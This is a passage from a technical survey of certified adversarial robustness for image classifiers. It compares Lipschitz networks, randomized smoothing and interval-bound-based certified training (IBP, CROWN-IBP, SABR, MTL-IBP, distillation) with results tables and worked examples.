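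It is less clear that annealing causes the gain. When Lai and colleagues tried β = 1, 3, 5 and 7 on CIFAR-100, certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 17.2% to 16.1% as the annealing grew stronger. At the two smaller radii, β made almost no difference. They list no run with β = 0, which would reduce their loss to that of Prach and Lampert, so most of the improvement may come from the temperature and offset.

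On larger networks, the benefit depends on the dataset. Logit annealing raised the certified accuracy of BRONet-L, the larger of the two CIFAR-10 networks, from 70.2% to 70.6% at 36/255 but lowered it from 43.0% to 42.5% at 108/255. The smaller network's certified accuracy fell 2 points at 108/255. On ImageNet, changing LiResNet's loss raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 16.9% to 18.7%. Adding a new pooling layer and the BRO layers raised it to 19.6%, so the loss accounts for two-thirds of the total gain.

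### Certified accuracy and generated training data

The table combines CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, from Lai et al. and Hu et al. AOL Large is Prach and Lampert's network, and BRONet-L uses logit annealing. The generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | r = 0 | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large | 136 million | No | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
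| BRONet-L | 68 million | No | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | No | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet-L | 68 million | Yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Training on generated data raises certified accuracy more than any recent change of loss or architecture. It adds 7.7, 10.2 and 12.0 points to BRONet-L at the three radii, and 6.0, 9.2 and 11.6 points to the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt. Without generated data, quadrupling LipNeXt's size lowers certified accuracy at 108/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Some of BRONet's gain may come from extra computation, because Lai and colleagues added three generated images to every real one and so processed four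 times as many images per step.

Among networks trained without generated data, AOL Large still has the highest certified accuracy at r = 108/255, but it is 10 points less accurate than BRONet-L at r = 0.

On ImageNet, BRONet's certified accuracy is 37.6%, 27.9% and 19.6% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, and its clean accuracy is 49.3%. Training with two million generated images raises the certified figures to 40.7%, 30.3% and 21.6%, a much smaller gain than on CIFAR-10. LipNeXt reaches 41.2% at 36/255 without generated data, but it has two billion parameters, about 23 times as many as BRONet. Hu and colleagues give no ImageNet results at the two larger radii.

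Results at radius 1 allow a direct comparison with smoothing. A two-billion-parameter LipNeXt trained separately for this radius certifies 22.4% of ImageNet images, compared with 14.2% for LiResNet. The LipNeXt model's accuracy at r = 0 is 41.0%.

### Deterministic certificates compared with smoothing

At the same radius of 1 on ImageNet, Gaussian training reaches 37% certified accuracy with its best noise level and SmoothAdv reaches 45%, both with far smaller networks. FT-CADIS reaches 60% using a diffusion denoiser and a pretrained classifier.

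Certified accuracy can only fall as the radius grows, so results at a larger radius give a lower bound where smoothing papers do not report CIFAR-10 results, such as at exactly 108/255 (about 0.42). Sun and colleagues' smoothed network certifies 59.3% at radius 0.5, and therefore at least 59.3% at 108/255. The best Lipschitz network at 108/255 reaches 49.0% without generated data and 55.8% with it. By the same argument, smoothing at least matches Lipschitz networks at 72/255 when neither uses extra data. The published results are not enough to determine which is better at 36/255.

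Smoothing probably leads in part because it places no limits on the base classifier, while every layer of a Lipschitz network must have a small Lipschitz constant. Standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, so Lipschitz methods cannot simply reuse the pretrained transformers that help denoised smoothing.

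Certifying a Lipschitz network takes one forward pass, whereas CERTIFY normally uses 100,000. For a system that must respond immediately, this difference can matter more than a large gap in certified accuracy.

The proof is also deterministic, whereas smoothing has a 0.1% chance of error, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable for security-critical uses. Cutting that chance to one in a million with the same 100,000 noisy copies lowers the largest possible radius only from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ, contrary to their claim that reducing it requires many more copies. The number of passes smoothing needs is a more serious drawback than its chance of error.

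A deterministic certificate depends on the layers satisfying their stated Lipschitz bound. Some earlier orthogonal layers compute their weights with an iteration that stops after a fixed number of steps. Lai and colleagues found that one of these, LOT, was still not orthogonal after 50 steps from a common random initialisation. A network with such layers can have a Lipschitz constant above 1, which would make a radius computed with L = 1 too large.

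## Training on bounds over a whole region of inputs

A Lipschitz constant has to hold across the whole input space, including large regions that contain no images. A bound that only has to hold near one training image can be tighter. The approach usually called certified training computes such a bound for a region around each image and trains the network on it. The region is nearly always an ℓ∞ box, which contains every input whose coordinates are all within ε of the image's. The certificates are deterministic, as for Lipschitz networks, but they cover one box size that the researcher picks in advance and do not give each image its own radius.

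### The verified loss

Ideally, training would minimise the worst loss anywhere in the box:

max CE( F(x′), y ), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

Computing this maximum exactly is NP-hard, so training needs an approximation. PGD finds a point x_adv in the box where the loss is high. The loss there cannot exceed the maximum, so adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the maximum, which cannot certify robustness. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham et al., 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still labelled correctly after PGD with 200 steps and ten restarts. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation of the same size that made the network label it a two.

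The verified loss is an upper bound. Suppose one can prove that, everywhere in the box, the correct class y leads class j by at least q_j, which may be negative. The verified loss is

L_ver = log( 1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−q_j) ).

This is ordinary cross-entropy with the guaranteed lead in place of the actual lead. If every q_j is positive, no point in the box changes the prediction. A verified loss below log 2, about 0.69, guarantees this, because every term in the sum must then be below 1.

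### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the cheapest way to compute the guaranteed leads. It keeps an interval for each coordinate and passes the intervals through the network layer by layer. For a linear layer Wz + b, let μ be the vector of interval midpoints and r the vector of half-widths. The layer turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU, max(0, z), never falls as z rises, so IBP simply applies it to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation costs about as much as two forward passes.

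Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂), which serve directly as the scores of two classes. The second class is correct, so the margin is the second unit minus the first. At x = (0.5, 0.2) the units are 0.3 and 0.7, and the margin is 0.4. With ε = 0.1, the intervals are:

| Quantity | IBP interval | True range |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
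| x₂ | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) | 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| Margin | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 |

IBP's lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.0, so it cannot rule out a tie. The true minimum is 0.2, because x₁ cancels and the margin equals 2x₂ throughout the box. IBP misses this because it bounds each unit separately, even though both units share the same inputs. The first unit reaches 0.5 only when x₁ is 0.6, and the second falls to 0.5 only when x₁ is 0.4, so the two cannot happen together. The verified loss is therefore 0.69, while the true worst loss is log(1 + e^−0.2) = 0.60.

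Gowal and colleagues remove some of this looseness by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of scores. If the same hidden unit contributes to both scores, bounding each score separately counts the unit's uncertainty twice. Subtracting the weights first lets part of that uncertainty cancel. This gave a small but consistent improvement in their tests.

On an ordinary network, IBP bounds are usually too loose to prove anything. Training on them changes the network so that they become tight. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, IBP certified 31.6% of the test images for Gowal and colleagues' network, and a solver that needs far more computation raised this only to 32.0%. At ε = 2/255, IBP certified 44.1% and the solver 50.0%.

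Training for tight bounds reduces accuracy. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with ε = 1/255, the IBP network labelled 16.0% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 6.1%, while ordinary training reached 51.2% on unaltered images. Part of the reason is that positive and negative weights cannot cancel in the matrix |W|, so keeping the intervals narrow rules out many useful combinations of features.

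IBP trains quickly. An epoch on MNIST took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training with seven search steps, and two minutes for an earlier method that trained on a convex relaxation.

### Ramp-up schedules

Training with the full box from the start tends to fail because the intervals widen from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the half-widths by 10 to 100, while a ReLU layer roughly halves them when the intervals are wide. Even at a factor of 10 per linear layer, a half-width of 2/255 would grow to more than 1,000 after seven linear layers. The verified loss would then be very large, and the easiest way to reduce it would be to shrink all the weights, regardless of what the images show.

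Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where the verified loss equals ordinary cross-entropy, and raise ε slowly to its final value. Their tests showed that this ramp-up is necessary. They also mix in the loss on the clean image:

L = κ · CE( F(x), y ) + (1 − κ) · L_ver,

and lower κ from 1 to ½ during training. The final ε can be larger than the one used for testing, which in their experience gives networks that generalise better.

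Later work shortened the ramp-up, which had taken hundreds of epochs, by starting from smaller random weights and adding regularisers that stabilise the bounds. According to *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026), recent methods also raise ε exponentially for the first quarter of the ramp-up and linearly after that. This keeps the box small for longer at the start.

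### CROWN-IBP and the trouble with tighter bounds

CROWN-IBP (Zhang et al., 2020) uses intervals for the hidden layers but a tighter method for the final margin. It bounds each ReLU above and below with straight lines, then works backwards through the network to get a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin. The minimum of this function over the input box is easy to compute and gives a lower bound on the margin.

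In the example, the inputs to both ReLUs are positive throughout the box, so each ReLU is a straight line there. Working backwards gives (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, whose minimum is 0.2. CROWN-IBP finds this exact minimum, while IBP gives 0.0. But during the ramp-up, CROWN-IBP gradually replaces its backward bound with the IBP bound, at a rate set by a parameter β.

Looser bounds seem to have an advantage in training mainly when the box is large. Müller and colleagues write that interval bounds consistently train better networks than tighter bounds do, but the results they collect are mixed. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP has a certified accuracy of 35.0% and CROWN-IBP 33.4%. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP is ahead on both clean accuracy (71.5% against 66.8%) and certified accuracy (54.0% against 52.9%).

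Jovanović and colleagues traced the problem in 2021 to the shape of the loss. Tighter bounds can jump or change sharply when the weights change slightly, which makes gradient descent unreliable. For example, when the input z to a ReLU can have either sign, the line below the ReLU is usually either 0 or z, whichever leaves less area between the upper and lower lines. If z ranges from −1.01 to 1, the line is 0, so the lower bound is 0. If z ranges from −1 to 1.01, the line is z, and the lower bound drops to −1. IBP gives a lower bound of 0 in both cases.

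*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses this by averaging the loss over random changes to the weights:

L_smooth(θ) = E_u[ L(θ + u) ], with u ∼ N(0, s²I).

Training adds the noise to the weights, not the images, so this method is unrelated to certification by randomized smoothing. If the loss jumps from 0 to 1 at some weight θ₀, averaging it over Gaussian noise with standard deviation s gives Φ((θ − θ₀)/s), which rises gradually and has a useful gradient near the jump.

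The method has two versions, PGPE and RGS. PGPE estimates the gradient from loss values alone, so it works even with bounds that have no derivative. RGS needs the derivatives but takes far less computation. Combined with tight relaxations, they beat the best earlier methods on the same architecture in many settings. So training on a tight bound can work well if the optimiser can handle the shape of the resulting loss.

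### SABR

Müller and colleagues took the opposite approach with SABR (small adversarial bounding regions). They kept the loose but well-behaved interval bounds and made the box smaller:

1. Run PGD to find an adversarial point x_adv in the full box.
2. Choose a half-width τ that is a fixed fraction of ε.
3. Move x_adv just far enough towards x that a box of half-width τ around it fits inside the full box.
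4. Pass this small box through the network with IBP and minimise its verified loss.

In the example, the margin is 2x₂, so the attack lowers x₂ to 0.1 and leaves x₁ at 0.5. For a half-size box, τ is 0.05, and step 3 moves the centre to (0.5, 0.15). The first hidden unit then lies between 0.25 and 0.45 and the second between 0.55 and 0.75. The lower bound on the margin is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10, halfway between IBP's 0.0 and the true minimum of 0.2.

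The SABR loss does not bound the worst loss in the full box, because a worse point may lie outside the small box. This does not weaken the certificate, because a separate verifier checks the full box after training. The usual verifiers use branch and bound. When their bounds are too loose, they pick a ReLU whose input can have either sign, treat the positive and negative cases separately, and try again. An image counts as uncertified if time runs out.

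Unstable ReLUs largely explain why verifiers fail on adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Müller and colleagues found that 65.5% of ReLUs were unstable after adversarial training, 3.7% after SABR and 1.2% after IBP. Verifying a SABR-trained network is therefore harder than verifying an IBP-trained one, but still feasible. It also requires a precise verifier. As the training box shrank, the accuracy certified by plain IBP fell quickly, while the accuracy certified by branch and bound rose at first.

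A smaller box helps because IBP's errors grow faster than the box. Müller and colleagues prove this for a ReLU layer whose inputs are more often negative than positive, which is typical of trained networks. They also compared each method's training gradient with the ordinary cross-entropy gradient on clean images. The average cosine similarity was 0.56 for IBP and 0.81 for SABR with a box one-twentieth of full size, so reducing the SABR loss conflicts less with accuracy.

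On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, SABR reached 79.2% clean accuracy and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 66.8% and 52.9% for IBP. At 8/255 it reached 52.4% and 35.1%, compared with 48.9% and 35.0%, so almost all of the gain there was in clean accuracy.

### MTL-IBP and the range between attack and bound

MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), combines an attack and a bound more directly:

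L = α · L_ver + (1 − α) · CE( F(x_adv), y ).

The verified loss covers the full box, and α sets its weight. At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is IBP. SABR has the same end points, since a box of size zero is just the adversarial point and a full-size box gives the ordinary IBP loss. In the two-unit example, the values in between are also almost the same:

| τ/ε for SABR, α for MTL-IBP | SABR's margin bound | SABR loss | MTL-IBP loss |
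|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (attack only) | 0.20 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.621 | 0.622 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.644 | 0.646 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.668 | 0.669 |
| 1 (full IBP) | 0.00 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A loss is expressive if a single parameter increases it continuously from the adversarial loss to the verified loss. Both methods have this property, which matters because the best point in the range differs between datasets and box sizes. Training too close to the adversarial loss gives an accurate network that no verifier can handle, while a loss too close to the verified loss makes the network easy to verify but inaccurate.

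The two methods are less alike in a deep network, where the bounds do not change linearly with the size of the box. MTL-IBP computes its bound on the full box, and this bound can be so loose that even a tiny α has a strong effect.

### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiably trained ones on both clean and attacked images. Two methods from 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a fixed teacher, much as a robust teacher can help train a smoothed classifier. The student has the same architecture.

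De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, published in February, matches the features that enter the last linear layer. The main version, CC-Dist, builds on CC-IBP, a relative of MTL-IBP that mixes the margins where MTL-IBP mixes the losses. CC-Dist adds the term

β Σᵢ max{ (lᵢ − tᵢ)², (uᵢ − tᵢ)² }.

Here tᵢ is the teacher's i-th feature on the clean image. The bounds lᵢ and uᵢ are weighted averages of the student's i-th feature at x_adv (weight 1 − α) and the lower and upper ends, respectively, of that feature's IBP interval (weight α). The term therefore penalises the greatest distance between tᵢ and any point in [lᵢ, uᵢ].

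Suppose that the teacher's features in this example are 0.2 and 0.8. At the adversarial point (0.5, 0.1) the student's features are 0.4 and 0.6, so with α = 0 the sum is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. With α = 1 the sum is computed from the full IBP intervals and is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. With α = 0.5 the mixed intervals run from 0.25 to 0.45 and from 0.55 to 0.75, and the sum is 0.125. Training both pulls the student's features towards the teacher's and narrows their intervals.

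De Palma trained each network six times. The average clean and certified accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark | CC-IBP, clean | CC-IBP, certified | CC-Dist, clean | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 79.8 | 63.5 | 81.6 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 54.1 | 34.9 | 55.2 | 35.1 |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 41.3 | 26.5 | 43.9 | 27.6 |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64, ε = 1/255 | 26.4 | 13.6 | 28.6 | 14.1 |

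The 95% confidence intervals overlap only for the gain in certified accuracy at 8/255. Similar terms for SABR and MTL-IBP also helped at 2/255 and on TinyImageNet, but brought no clear gain at 8/255. The students are much easier to verify than the teacher. On 500 CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, the verifier certified 64.4% for the student and 1.2% for the teacher.

AD-CERT, which Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, introduced in June, keeps the teacher out of the bounds altogether. Its loss is

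L = (1 − α) · KL( t(x) ‖ s(x_adv) ) + α · L_ver,

where t and s are the softmax probabilities of teacher and student. For a fixed adversarial point, the divergence has the same gradient as cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities as soft labels. AD-CERT is therefore MTL-IBP with soft labels in the adversarial half.

As in CAT-RS, soft labels give the network a finite target. If the teacher assigns probability 0.9 to cat and 0.1 to dog, the divergence is smallest when the cat's score exceeds the dog's by log 9, or about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss smoother.

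AD-CERT had the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks that they compared:

| Benchmark | AD-CERT, clean | AD-CERT, certified | CC-Dist, clean | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 79.2 | 65.1 | 81.6 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 53.7 | 35.8 | 55.1 | 35.5 |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | 40.1 | 28.2 | 43.8 | 27.9 |

Its lead in certified accuracy is at most half a point, which is within the normal variation between training runs, and CC-Dist is 1.4 to 3.7 points better on clean images. I would not call either method better overall based on these figures.

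Melis and colleagues also report that AD-CERT led CC-Dist by up to 5.4 points when they trained both in the same software with the same teacher. But they trained CC-Dist with the settings they had used for AD-CERT, and its certified accuracy at 2/255 was only 59.8%, almost 5 points below its published figure. Most of the lead is therefore probably due to the settings suiting AD-CERT better.

### How much of the progress is tuning

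Comparisons between certified training methods usually use one network per method, and each network has a different balance between clean and certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues compared whole Pareto fronts instead. A network is on the Pareto front if no other network does better on one of the two accuracies without doing worse on the other.

For each method and benchmark, an automatic search over the training settings ran three times, with 100 trials per run. The settings included the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the size of the training box and the parameters specific to each method. The search used quick verifiers to estimate certified accuracy. A branch-and-bound verifier then checked a selection of the best networks, with up to 1,000 seconds per image.

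The table compares earlier published results with a network from the tuned front that strikes a similar or better balance. Each pair gives clean and certified accuracy in per cent:

| Benchmark | Method | Published | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | IBP | 66.8 / 52.9 | 71.4 / 55.5 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.5 / 54.0 | 76.8 / 59.9 |
| | SABR | 79.2 / 62.8 | 82.0 / 64.1 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.1 / 63.2 | 80.0 / 64.0 |
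| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | IBP | 48.9 / 35.0 | 52.6 / 35.1 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.3 / 33.4 | 55.1 / 33.8 |
| | SABR | 52.4 / 35.1 | 54.9 / 35.0 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.4 / 35.4 | 55.3 / 34.5 |
| TinyImageNet, ε = 1/255 | IBP | 25.9 / 17.9 | 34.2 / 20.8 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.6 / 17.9 | 32.4 / 20.7 |
| | SABR | 28.9 / 20.5 | 40.6 / 28.9 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.6 / 26.1 | 39.8 / 30.5 |

Researchers had under-tuned the older methods. CROWN-IBP gains more than 5 points on both measures at 2/255 and almost 9 points of clean accuracy at 8/255. One reason is that later work had dropped the gradual shift from clean to verified loss, controlled by κ in Gowal and colleagues' objective. Kaulen and colleagues found this shift to be among the most important settings for both IBP and CROWN-IBP.

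At 8/255, the choice of method hardly matters after tuning. All four methods contribute to the combined front, and their certified accuracies in the table range from 33.8% to 35.1%. AD-CERT's 35.8% is less than 4 points above the 32.0% that Gowal and colleagues reached in 2018. SortNet, a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant for the ℓ∞ norm, reaches 40.4% at this box size with 54.8% clean accuracy. The limit therefore seems to come from ordinary ReLU networks or from interval bounds, and mixing the same losses in a new way is unlikely to remove it.

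At the smaller box sizes, SABR and MTL-IBP are well ahead of the older methods. On TinyImageNet, one tuned SABR network has higher clean accuracy than an MTL-IBP network (42.1% against 39.8%) but lower certified accuracy (27.4% against 30.7%). On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, their highest listed certified accuracies are nearly the same, at 64.4% for SABR and 64.5% for MTL-IBP.

Tuning can also achieve about as much as distillation from a teacher. At 2/255, the tuned SABR network has 82.0% clean and 64.1% certified accuracy, close to CC-Dist's averages of 81.6% and 64.4%. On TinyImageNet, MTL-IBP without a teacher has higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT at nearly the same clean accuracy. De Palma's comparison with CC-IBP still suggests that distillation helps, but it is unclear whether it would help as much after equally thorough tuning.

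The tuned figures are too high. Kaulen and colleagues first chose settings on the test set, as is common practice, and then repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using a fifth of the training images as a validation set. At 2/255, every validation-tuned front was worse throughout than the front from tuning on the test set, and at 8/255 nearly all were. They conclude that published results substantially overstate how well these networks generalise. Some of the gap could instead come from having fewer images to train on.

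Chance also affected which settings looked best. When Kaulen and colleagues retrained the selected settings with three random seeds, some produced networks that were worse than others on both measures. The standard deviation was at most half a point, so the team disregards differences smaller than that. The quick verifiers were also sometimes unreliable. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, their ranking of the selected networks correlated at only 0.33 with the final ranking, so the search may have missed better settings.

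Verification is also slow. Checking the selected SABR networks at 2/255 took 1,585 hours. Lowering the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image cut this to 227 hours without changing the Pareto front.

### Box sizes and ℓ2 radii

A certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 looks as though it concerns much smaller perturbations than one at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 or 108/255. But ε limits the change to each coordinate separately. The corners of a box with half-width ε in d dimensions lie at a distance of ε√d from the centre, which for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image gives:

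| Half-width ε | Largest ℓ2 ball inside the box | Distance to the corners |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.008 | 0.43 |
| 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |

A certificate for the box covers every ℓ2 perturbation up to the length in the middle column, but covers longer ones only in some directions. An ℓ2 certificate covers the whole box only if its radius reaches the corners, so neither type of figure can replace the other. A network certified at 8/255 may have an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.03, far below what smoothing or Lipschitz methods provide.

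An ℓ2 certificate that reaches the corners of the box also proves robustness inside it, which makes one comparison valid. At 2/255, Salman and colleagues' best smoothed classifier certifies 68.2% of the images, slightly more than AD-CERT's 65.1%, though the smoothed classifier probably benefited from extra training data. At 8/255, networks trained on the box itself do better. They certify about 35% of the images, while SmoothAdv without extra data certifies between 24% and 29%, judging by its results at radii 1.5 and 1.75.
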